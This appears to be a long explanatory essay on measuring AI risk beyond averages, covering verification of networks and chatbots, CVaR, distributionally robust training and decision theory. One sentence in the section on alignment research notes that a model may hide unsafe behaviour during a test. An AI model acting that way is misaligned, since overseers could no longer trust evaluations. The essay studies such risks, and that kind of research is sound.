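A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but these proofs are weak evidence because ACT made ten such errors elsewhere, and the proposers of the transformer problems warn that those problems may not expose a faulty verifier. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the real network rounds at every step. Ladner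 and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

### Language models

Verifying a chatbot over everything a user might type is far harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every one. A proof becomes feasible only if the set of messages has a structure the verifier can use, such as a fixed grammar. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

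People who want harmful answers can try many inputs and automate the search. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks between 2023 and 2025 and more than 200 on defences, and finds that most defences have no provable guarantee.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on the probability that a model's response to a single fixed prompt violates a rule. Its program explores the possible responses in order of probability and checks each complete one. Suppose responses with a total probability of 70% pass the check, responses with a total of 12% fail, and the remaining 18% are unresolved. The chance of a violation must then be between 12%, if all the unresolved responses pass, and 30%, if they all fail.

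The experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that combined ordinary test requests with instructions designed to elicit bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%. For toxic text from Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 279 of 300 prompts as risky. Random sampling, also with a proof for each prompt, certified only 34, even though it ran the model more than four times as often.

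These proofs cover far larger models than any in the competition, but only responses of at most 32 tokens, and the number of possible responses grows rapidly with length. They also depend on how an automatic checker classifies toxicity. A prompt that BEAVER certified as safe could still produce a violation nearly one time in ten. To certify a rate below one in a million, the program would have to leave no more than a millionth of the probability unresolved. For toxicity in Qwen3-4B, the model with the most prompts certified as safe, an average of 22% remained unresolved. So the method is currently much better at proving that a prompt is dangerous than at proving that one is safe enough for uses where failures would be severe.

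### Should alignment research bound the tail?

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that research on keeping advanced AI under human control should stop relying on average performance. Unlike ordinary AI research, which shows what a system can do, alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. The 0.1% of cases that failed are therefore more informative than a score of 99.9%. A model may also hide unsafe behaviour during a test. Navaie wants researchers to bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes, and to demand stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse.

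In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its main claim. All four were about attacks or robustness, where such results are the paper's subject. The study covered only ten papers, coded by one person, so it can't show how common either practice is.

The argument has a problem if S is the whole world. Two medical chatbots may each give fatal advice in response to some message. Having no chatbot also has a fatal worst case, because some patient whom a chatbot would have sent to hospital will stay at home and die. All three options have the same W(S), so we cannot choose between them by worst case alone, even if one kills a thousand times as many people as another.

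Navaie partly avoids this by asking for a bound on both the probability and the size of the worst outcomes. But such a bound depends on the distribution of cases, which may be unknown. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can cover every input to a general-purpose system, yet treats any catastrophic failure rate above zero as unacceptable until "exhaustive analysis" shows otherwise. Taken literally, that standard would rule out every such system. The demand for evidence in proportion to severity is more workable, although it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

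A robustness proof can also succeed without showing that the model is safe. A model that calls every patient healthy is perfectly robust, since no change to the scan changes its answer. A model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs could pass, because adding or removing a drain is a much bigger change than the proof covers. The National Academies similarly note that simple changes to pixels often cannot describe weather. Even the more realistic properties in the 2026 competition cover very small sets of inputs. In one group of problems, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

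Some researchers use a second network to generate realistic changes to an input, then try to prove that the classifier handles all of them. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 64 of 72 such claims for slanted handwritten digits and refuted the other 8. These proofs cover only the images the second network can produce, which may not include every way people slant their digits.

### Restricting the operating conditions

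Engineers can make S smaller by limiting where and how people use a system. The ACAS Xu networks take only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a verifier can cover whole regions of flight conditions rather than tiny boxes around examples. The competition's problems for some controllers with two to six variables covered every state within stated limits, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these problems, proving 6 and refuting 6.

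This makes the worst case finite and useful for comparing systems, but only while the system stays within its limits. Suppose the loss never exceeds B inside them, and a fraction q of cases fall outside without anyone noticing, with losses of up to M. Then

R(h) ≤ (1 − q) × B + q × M

If M is 4,000 and q is one in a million, the unnoticed cases can add as much to the expected risk as System Q's severe failures do. A proof that covers only cases inside the limits doesn't bound q, so developers have to estimate it as they would the probability of any other rare event. People also still face the cases that the limits exclude. When Waymo stopped its paid freeway trips, some of those passengers presumably travelled with human drivers instead.

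For a chatbot, enforcing such limits usually requires a filter that recognises forbidden messages, and the filter is another classifier that can fail. One group of problems in the 2026 competition tested small networks that could serve as filters, including one for medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers reworded every sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box containing the points for all the versions, and asked whether the filter gave the right answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN proved that it did for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found a point where the filter was wrong in each of the other 662. Some of these errors may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. However, a new rewording can fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

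## What can be optimised or reported instead of the average?

The average loss can hide severe failures, while the worst-case loss does not reflect how often they happen. Many other ways of summarising losses lie between these two. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, survey those used in machine learning. They argue that developers should look at the whole distribution of a model's losses and decide which of its properties needs to be good, because the mean is only one candidate.

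The choice of measure affects how Systems P and Q rank. Q has the lower mean loss, 0.009 against 0.010, but P ranks better on several of the alternatives. P causes more minor harms (loss 1) than Q but never has Q's one-in-a-million severe failure (loss 4,000).

### Penalties for spread

One option is to add a penalty for how much the loss varies from case to case:

E[L] + λσ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss, and λ sets how heavily it is weighted. Harry Markowitz used a version with the variance, σ², in his work on investment portfolios. The standard deviation is 0.1 for P and 4.0 for Q, and nearly all of Q's comes from the severe failures. With λ = 1, P scores 0.11 and Q scores 4.01. P's score is lower, and therefore better, for any λ above about 0.00026.

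Developers should report σ even if they don't want to minimise it, because it shows how reliable the test average is. On a test of 10,000 cases, the typical error in Q's average is 4.0/√10,000 = 0.04, more than four times Q's expected risk.

As a target for optimisation, though, the formula is flawed because it penalises variation even when that variation comes from lower losses. Suppose one system has a loss of 10 in every case, and another has a loss of 10 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second is never worse and sometimes better, yet with λ = 1 it scores 12 (a mean of 9 plus a standard deviation of 3), which is worse than the first system's 10.

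Exponential tilting avoids this by putting extra weight on high losses only:

(1/γ) × ln E[e^(γL)]

Financial researchers call this measure the entropic risk, and it has a long history in reinforcement learning. It is close to the mean when γ is close to 0 and approaches the maximum loss as γ grows. Choosing γ is difficult. At γ = 0.0001, Q still scores slightly lower than P. At 0.001, P scores 0.010 and Q 0.059, and at 0.01, P still scores 0.010 while Q scores about 2,600. Few people could say which γ expresses their view of a fatal error, and the right value changes with the units used for the losses.

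### Cut-offs and tail averages

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a system does not exceed in a stated fraction β of cases:

VaR_β = the smallest u for which P(L ≤ u) ≥ β

At β = 99.9%, the VaR is 1 for both systems. Q's VaR stays at 1 up to β = 99.9999% and then jumps to 4,000. Up to that level, the VaR would be the same even if each severe failure caused a loss of 4 million. VaR is easy to report, since a developer can sort the test losses and read one off, but Holland and Tanabe note that such quantiles are hard to minimise directly.

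CVaR, the average loss within the worst fraction α of cases, does depend on how bad the tail is. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that it equals

CVaR_α = the minimum over t of { t + (1/α) × E[max(0, L − t)] }

The number t is a cut-off, and the second term adds the average excess above it, multiplied by 1/α. For Q with α = 0.1%, the best t is 1. The excess is then 3,999 in one case per million, so the CVaR is 1 + 1,000 × 0.000001 × 3,999, or about 5.0. The formula is useful because the training algorithm can adjust t and the model together, so a developer need not know the cut-off in advance.

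Over the worst 1% of cases, P's CVaR is 1.0, because those cases are exactly its minor harms. Q's is 0.9, with 0.4 from severe failures and 0.5 from minor ones, so Q still does better. Over the worst 0.1%, P's CVaR remains 1.0 and Q's is about 5.0. The order changes at α = 0.9%, so Q does better at 1% and P at 0.8%, and it would be hard to explain to a patient why 1% was the right level to use.

CVaR also depends on what counts as a case. A health service may care more about its total loss for the year than about the loss from each patient. If failures are independent, the average total over the worst 1% of years is about 10,300 for P and 23,000 for Q. P is therefore better when the cases are years, although Q was better at the same 1% level when they were patients. The yearly figure would also change if Q's failures tended to occur together, but the CVaR over single patients would not.

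### Coherence, and why CVaR is a worst average

In finance, Artzner and colleagues proposed conditions that a reasonable measure of risk should meet, and called a measure that meets them coherent. There are four:

- If one system's loss is never higher than another's, its risk is not higher either.
- Adding a fixed loss c to every case adds c to the risk.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two systems together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

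CVaR meets all four conditions. The mean plus standard deviation fails the first, as the example with losses of 10 showed, tilting fails the third, and VaR fails the fourth. Suppose two independent devices each fail with probability 0.6% and a loss of 100. Each has a 99% VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one fails is about 1.2%, so their combined 99% VaR is 100. A developer could therefore make a dangerous system look safe by reporting the VaR of each part separately.

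The third condition is questionable in safety work. A hospital that can absorb one disaster may not be able to absorb two, so twice the loss may be more than twice as bad. The condition is easier to accept if the loss figures already include that extra harm.

Apart from technical conditions, every coherent measure is equal to the highest average loss over some set of distributions. For CVaR, we can see why directly. Give each case z a weight w(z) that says how many times as common it becomes. The weights must average 1, and no weight may exceed 1/α. Now choose the weights to make the average loss as high as possible:

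maximum of E[w(Z) × L], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

Assigning the largest allowed weight, 1/α, to cases in order, starting with the worst, gives the largest weighted average. Once a fraction α of the cases has this weight, the average weight is already α × (1/α) = 1, so every other case must get 0. The result is the plain average over the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR. This is why CVaR gives the bound on deployment risk that Löhr and colleagues use.

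The same argument applies to groups that nobody has labelled. If a group makes up a fraction p of the population, removing everyone else makes its members 1/p times as common, so the group's average loss can't exceed the CVaR over the worst fraction p. Holland and Tanabe give a more general version of this result and suggest that it may let developers protect groups they cannot identify.

### Worst groups and worst distributions

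If the records do identify the groups, a developer can use the worst-group loss:

max over g of R_g(h)

In the clinic where 2% of patients have an unusual anatomy, Model A has the lower average error, but its worst-group error is 30%, compared with 1.6% for Model B, so B is much better by the worst-group criterion. A milder criterion adds the standard deviation between the groups' risks to the mean, giving 0.056 for A and 0.016 for B.

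Worst-group loss is one kind of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), in which the developer picks a set U of distributions and minimises

max over D in U of E_D[L(h(X), Y)]

If U contains every possible mixture of the groups, the highest average always comes from a mixture made up of one group, so the formula reduces to the worst-group loss. Other versions put into U every distribution within some distance ε of the test distribution D₀. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

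KL(D, D₀) = E_D[ln(D(Z)/D₀(Z))]

which averages the logarithm of how much more likely D makes each case. The highest mean in this set is the minimum, over all positive γ, of ε/γ plus the tilted loss. Tilting and this form of DRO are therefore close relatives, though the best γ varies from model to model.

A distance that is small for one system can be large for another. With ε = 0.0001, P's rate of minor harm can rise from 1% to about 1.14%, so its highest mean is 0.011. With the same ε, Q's rate of severe failures can rise from 1 to about 38 per million, so its highest mean is about 0.16. Whether that allowance is reasonable depends on what the hospital knows about severe failures, which ε does not reflect. These sets also change only how common the tested cases are. Researchers can include new inputs by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases would have to move, but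 they then have to decide which inputs count as close.

### Minimax loss and minimax regret

The minimax rule chooses the model with the smallest maximum loss. The maxima are 1 for P and 4,000 for Q, so it chooses P, and it would do so even if Q failed only once in a trillion cases. The rule can't rank models that all have an infinite maximum loss. Holland and Tanabe point out that this happens with every prediction of a normally distributed quantity when the loss is the squared error.

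A hospital can apply the rule to expected risks instead. Suppose it knows only that Q's rate of severe failures is between 0 and 3 per million, the range given by the rule of three after a million cases without a severe failure. Q's mean is then between 0.005 and 0.017, while P's is 0.010. The hospital would again choose P, because P's mean is lower than the highest possible mean for Q.

That comparison ignores how much the hospital loses if Q turns out to be safe. Regret includes it. If s is the true rate, the regret of choosing h is

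R_s(h) − min over h′ of R_s(h′)

If the hospital chooses P and Q never fails severely, its regret is 0.010 − 0.005 = 0.005. If it chooses Q and the rate is 3 per million, its regret is 0.017 − 0.010 = 0.007. Minimax regret therefore narrowly favours P. If the upper limit were 2 per million, the regret of choosing Q would fall to 0.003 and minimax regret would favour Q, though P would still have the lower worst-case mean. Q would need about 1.2 million test cases without a severe failure to be preferred on regret, and 2.4 million to be preferred on worst-case mean. Sending five-twelfths of patients to Q and the rest to P would cut the maximum regret to 0.003.

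The weakness of regret is that it depends on which other options exist. Suppose a stripped-down version of Q has a mean of 0.001 if Q's severe-failure rate is zero and 0.05 if the rate is 3 per million. Nobody using the rule would choose it, because its maximum regret is 0.04. But adding it to the options raises the maximum regret of P to 0.009 and leaves Q's at 0.007, so under the rule the hospital should now switch from P to Q, a result many people find hard to accept.

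| Criterion | System P | System Q | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.010 | 0.009 | Q |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.11 | 4.01 | P |
| Tilted loss, γ = 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.059 | P |
| VaR, 99.9% | 1 | 1 | neither |
| CVaR, worst 1% of cases | 1.0 | 0.9 | Q |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of cases | 1.0 | 5.0 | P |
| Highest mean within a KL divergence of 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.16 | P |
| Maximum loss | 1 | 4,000 | P |
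| Highest mean, 0 to 3 severe failures per million | 0.010 | 0.017 | P |
| Maximum regret, 0 to 3 per million | 0.005 | 0.007 | P |

P leads in most rows, but that is not a reason to prefer it, since anyone could add rows with levels that favour Q. Once a developer has picked a family of criteria, the level or the set determines the ranking. A report that names CVaR without its α, or robustness without its set, therefore omits what determined the ranking. A developer who picks the level after seeing the results can often choose which of the two ranks first.

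### Training for the worst group

The experiments in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made worst-group training popular. In the first task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land, so a network could do well on average by looking at the background. In the second, it had to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. In the third, it had to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" were a misleading clue.

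Their method, group DRO, keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. In essence, each round multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1, and η = 1, the second group's weight rises from 50% to 73%, so the network's next adjustments depend mostly on that group.

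At first group DRO barely worked. The networks were large enough to memorise the training data, including the 56 unusual birds, so the worst-group training loss was already close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing to reduce. In the hair-colour task, ordinary training and group DRO both reached only 41.1% accuracy on new photographs of the worst group. The researchers then prevented memorisation, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters far more heavily than usual. For the bird images, the heavier penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%, but lowered that of ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%. Ordinary training did worse because the network could no longer fit every example, and it fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one.

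They searched more widely for good settings, then compared group DRO with ordinary training and with a simpler remedy that samples every group equally often.

| Accuracy on new cases | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Birds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour, average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
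| Sentence pairs, average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Sentence pairs, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks but none on the sentence task, where some groups were harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that for the kind of loss surface neural networks have, there may be no fixed weights that lead to the group DRO solution.

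They describe the loss in average accuracy as small, but on the bird images the overall error rate more than doubles, from 3.0% to 6.5%. For hair colour, suppose blond men are as rare in use as in the training data and had the highest error rate under ordinary training. Among 100,000 photographs, group DRO would then avoid about 350 errors on blond men and make about 2,350 more on everyone else. In medicine, a similar exchange could be worthwhile if the rare group's errors were missed cancers and the others were unnecessary appointments. If all the errors are equally harmful, the case for group DRO has to rest on fairness, or on the possibility that the rare group will be more common in deployment.

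### Later comparisons

Group DRO also needs a group label on every training case. For models of tabular data, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that a new method using estimated groups averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy across five datasets, compared with 71.8% for Group DRO using the true groups. The difference is small and was reported by the new method's developers, but it suggests that a method can perform well on the worst group without these labels.

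The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of method. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested different groupings with both group DRO and resampling, and some groupings lowered worst-group accuracy below that of the baseline. Results also depend heavily on the set of distributions that DRO considers. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) compared methods on an income prediction task where the data shifted between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with DRO over a general set of distributions, and 56% with group DRO. The paper's own method, which also allows for uncertainty within each group, reached 61%, but the margin of error is wide enough that it and group DRO may not differ.

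Deep feature reweighting is a simpler alternative that retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network, using equal numbers of examples from each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared it with group DRO when data are scarce. Most of the datasets had 800 training images, with only 8 in each minority group. Over nine datasets, the mean worst-group accuracy was 22% before any correction, 36% after retraining the last layer and 48% after group DRO. All the tasks had two possible answers, so even the group DRO mean was below the 50% that random guessing would be expected to score in every group.

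The best method in the study, which Bender helped invent, averaged 63%. It generates altered images, such as the same face with a fainter watermark, and an expert checks whether the correct answer has changed. The expert in the study was a second network trained on balanced data, which a hospital with 8 unusual patients would not have. The study also tested retraining only the last layer, but it did so on images the network had already been trained on, which that method's inventors advise against, so the 36% reported for it is probably too low.

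Average accuracy can also fall under the simpler method, last-layer retraining. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists an average accuracy of 88.6% for ordinary training on a collection of chest X-rays and 78.9% after last-layer retraining. On the bird images, the same change raised the average from 84.1% to 92.2%, so a developer can't assume that protecting the worst group will have the same effect on average accuracy in every dataset.

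### When a tail criterion leads back to the error rate

In the clinic, the CVaR over the worst 2% of patients is 0.79 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B. Model A therefore scores better on this criterion, even though it is wrong about 30% of the unusual patients. Its CVaR gives a valid upper limit of 79% on that group's error rate, but this is too far above the actual 30% to be useful.

Holland (2024) explains in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* that if every loss is 0 or 1, the error rate p determines the whole loss distribution. CVaR is then the smaller of 1 and p/α, and the tilted loss is (1/γ) × ln(1 + p(e^γ − 1)). Neither can fall when the error rate rises, so a model with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR and the lowest tilted loss. The same is true of VaR and of DRO with common divergences. Holland calls this criterion collapse. CVaR may even be less informative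 than the error rate, because it equals 1 for every model that errs on more than a fraction α of cases.

Developers seldom train on the 0-or-1 loss, because it gives an algorithm no gradual improvement to follow. They use a smooth substitute that also depends on how confident the model is. Holland proves that using a substitute does not always lead to a different result from minimising the error rate. If a task has two answers and the model is flexible enough to represent any rule, minimising the tilted version of a standard substitute loss also minimises the error rate. The proof doesn't cover CVaR, which ignores all differences below its cut-off, or tasks with more than two answers.

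Holland trained networks on four sets of images and chose each method's settings by accuracy on held-out data. For tilting, this rule selected γ = 0 in every trial, which is ordinary average-loss training. The selected versions of all the methods had nearly the same test accuracy, partly because choosing settings by accuracy favours the lowest error rate. Developers make the same mistake when they train with a tail criterion and then keep the version with the best average score.

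The collapse does not affect P and Q because their losses take more than two values. Averaging the worst 1% of cases achieves very little if all errors count equally, so a developer who wants a tail criterion to make a difference should first grade the errors by harm, or use groups.

### Few cases and wrong labels

The worst 0.1% of 10,000 test cases is ten cases. For System Q, those ten will almost certainly include no severe failures, so the estimated CVaR will be 1.0, the same as P's. If the test happens to include one, the estimate will be (4,000 + 9)/10, or about 401. The true value is 5.0, and a test of this size will almost never give an estimate close to it. To reduce the typical error to about 10%, the developer would need around 100 severe failures, and so about 100 million cases. The mean has a similar problem, since its estimate would be about 0.005 without a severe failure and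 0.405 with one, but readers are more likely to trust a report of tail risk to reflect rare, severe failures.

Small groups cause the same problem during development. Most of Delzer and Bender's minority groups had only two images in the set used to choose between versions of a model, so a version's accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They mainly blame this unreliable selection for the fact that group DRO sometimes did better with imperfect group labels than with the true ones. Group DRO also assumes that the few training examples from a small group represent the cases from that group that will come up later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) calls this a strong assumption and shows that most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the smallest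 bird group changed.

Mistakes in the data do more damage to a tail criterion than to an average. Holland gives a small example in which one classifier is right about two ordinary kinds of case but badly wrong about an outlier, while another is right about the outlier but mildly wrong about everything else. If the outlier makes up 10% of the data, the first classifier errs 10% of the time and the second 90%. But with a standard smooth loss, the first has a maximum loss of about 4.0 and the second about 2.1, so minimising the maximum selects the second. If the outlier is a mislabelled case, the developer has given up a good model to fit an error in the data.

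With 10,000 cases, ten wrong labels are enough to fill the worst 0.1%, because a good model will confidently predict a different label and incur a large loss on each. Some researchers respond with criteria that emphasise difficult cases but ignore the most extreme losses. But for System Q, ignoring the worst 1 case in 10,000 would remove every severe failure and leave a mean of 0.0049, about half of P's. The size of a loss alone doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a missed tumour, but a radiologist could do so by checking the ten scans, which would not take long.

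## Would expected value with the right costs be enough?

A hospital that worries about System Q's severe failures could raise the loss it assigns to them instead of using CVaR or minimax regret. Q has a lower mean loss than P only because that loss is set at 4,000. At 5,000 the two systems tie, and at 10,000 Q's mean loss is 0.015 and P's is 0.010.

Defenders of expected value have an answer to most of the problems with averages. If a disaster seems to count for too little, they would say the developer gave it too low a cost. If nobody knows a probability, they would have the decision-maker average using the best available estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which concerns the risk of disaster from advanced AI, argues that there is no alternative to rough and contested probabilities when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned NASA about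 the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to rely on.

### Why maximise an expectation at all?

Decision theorists usually work with utility, a number for how good an outcome is, instead of loss. If option A leads to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Setting u to minus the loss turns this into expected risk with the sign reversed. An old argument for maximising it is that people who do so come out ahead in the long run, but that is little comfort if an early disaster ends the run. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a better argument, which starts from a person's preferences between lotteries. They assumed four conditions:

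- Completeness: the person prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same in both, and likewise for any other percentage.

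They proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The person's preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. He derived both a utility function and a single set of probabilities from a person's choices. Under his version of independence, the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same result whenever an event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does. On this view, a hospital's choice implies probabilities even if the hospital refuses to state them. If it accepts the costs in the example and keeps P, it is acting as if Q's rate of severe failures were at least 1.25 per million.

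Continuity rules out infinite losses. If a death had an infinite loss, every option with any chance of a death would have the same infinite expected loss, and the hospital could not rank them. Very large finite losses cause a related problem, known as Pascal's mugging. Somebody who describes a big enough catastrophe can make even a tiny probability of it outweigh everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Some philosophers would round very small probabilities down to zero. But if the hospital did this for anything up to one in a million per case, it would ignore all of Q's severe failures, even though it should expect about one a year.

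### Aversion to disasters as a curved utility function

Expected utility allows fifty deaths to count as more than fifty times as bad as one. In the earlier choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, suppose the cost of d deaths is d^1.2. Fifty deaths then have about 109 times the cost of one, and the expected costs of the two options are 0.0010 and 0.0011. The second option is now worse, although its expected number of deaths is half that of the first.

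Economists call a person risk-averse if each extra unit of loss lowers their utility by more than the one before. Such a person would rather lose 10 for certain than face an even chance of losing 0 or 20.

Curvature can also account for failures that happen together, if the developer applies it to the total harm. Suppose the cost is the square of the number of failures. In the earlier example of a million cases, about 10,000 independent failures would have a cost of about 100 million. A shared fault with a 1% chance of making every case fail would have an expected cost of 10 billion, a hundred times as much.

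Curvature is a less convincing explanation of caution about small losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a theorem by Matthew Rabin about someone who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If that person maximises expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Many people would refuse the first bet, but it's hard to believe they would all refuse the second.

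### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg questioned whether a rational person needs a single set of probabilities. In his example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
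| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely, since yellow wins either way. The choices violate the sure-thing principle, yet many people stand by them after hearing this.

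Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain such choices by supposing that the person has too little information to settle on one set of probabilities and so considers a whole set C of them. The person values each act f by its lowest expected utility over that set:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the last column of the table gives the values, which match what most people choose. The hospital was already using this rule when it compared P and Q by their worst-case means.

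Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage did, but they require independence only when the option mixed in is one whose outcome is certain. They also require that hedging never hurts. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 under the rule. If a fair coin decides which of the two colours will win, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the proportions of black and yellow, so the combined bet is worth 1/3.

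The rule may seem too pessimistic, and Ellsberg considered a compromise, a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case. For Q, the best estimate of the mean is 0.009 and the worst case is 0.017. If the hospital gives the best estimate a weight of ρ, Q's score is 0.009ρ + 0.017(1 − ρ). This is below P's 0.010 only if ρ is above 0.875, so the hospital would need to be quite confident in the estimate to choose Q.

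### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Other critics accept that the probabilities are known but deny that a rational person must weight outcomes in proportion to them. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a risk function r, which sets how much a person cares about benefits that arrive only with probability p. With the outcomes in order from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

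REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up fails with probability 0.2 (utility 1), does moderately well with probability 0.5 (utility 4), very well with probability 0.29 (utility 6) and amazingly well with probability 0.01 (utility 7). The start-up therefore gives at least 1 for certain, 3 more with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.3, and a last 1 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01, slightly better than the stable job. Replacing each probability p in this sum with r(p) = p² lowers the start-up's value to 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, which makes the stable job clearly better.

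Using p² is equivalent to drawing two independent outcomes and counting only the worse one. For single patients, this roughly doubles the weight of any rare harm, minor or severe, so Q still scores better than P (a loss of 0.018 against 0.020). If the hospital instead applies the same function to its total loss for a year, and failures are independent, P scores better (about 10,100 against 11,100). As with CVaR, the ranking can depend on whether the hospital applies the rule to single patients or to yearly totals.

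Buchak's best evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million added to each option, so these preferences violate independence. Buchak's formula allows them. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes and r(p) = p², the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.020 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012, while the certain $1 million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.990.

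Some defenders of expected utility reply that getting nothing feels worse to someone who has just turned down a certain million, so the outcomes differ and nobody has broken a rule. But if outcomes can be redescribed freely enough, almost any set of choices would count as consistent with expected utility. Philosophers are still developing Buchak's approach, for example in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026).

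### Refusing free information

The strongest objections to the rival theories concern sequences of decisions, and Ellsberg's urn illustrates the problem. Suppose somebody who uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule must choose between "black or yellow", worth 2/3, and "red or yellow", worth 1/3. Before choosing, they can find out for free whether the ball is yellow.

If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance that it is red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is black lies between 0 and 2/3, so the rule now favours red. Anyone who takes the information therefore ends up with a bet on "red or yellow", which is worth only 1/3 before the news. Without the information they would keep "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3, so they would give up as much as a third of the prize to avoid hearing the news. Someone with a single probability for each outcome never has this reason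 to refuse free information, because the news cannot make them switch to a bet in a way they would consider a mistake beforehand.

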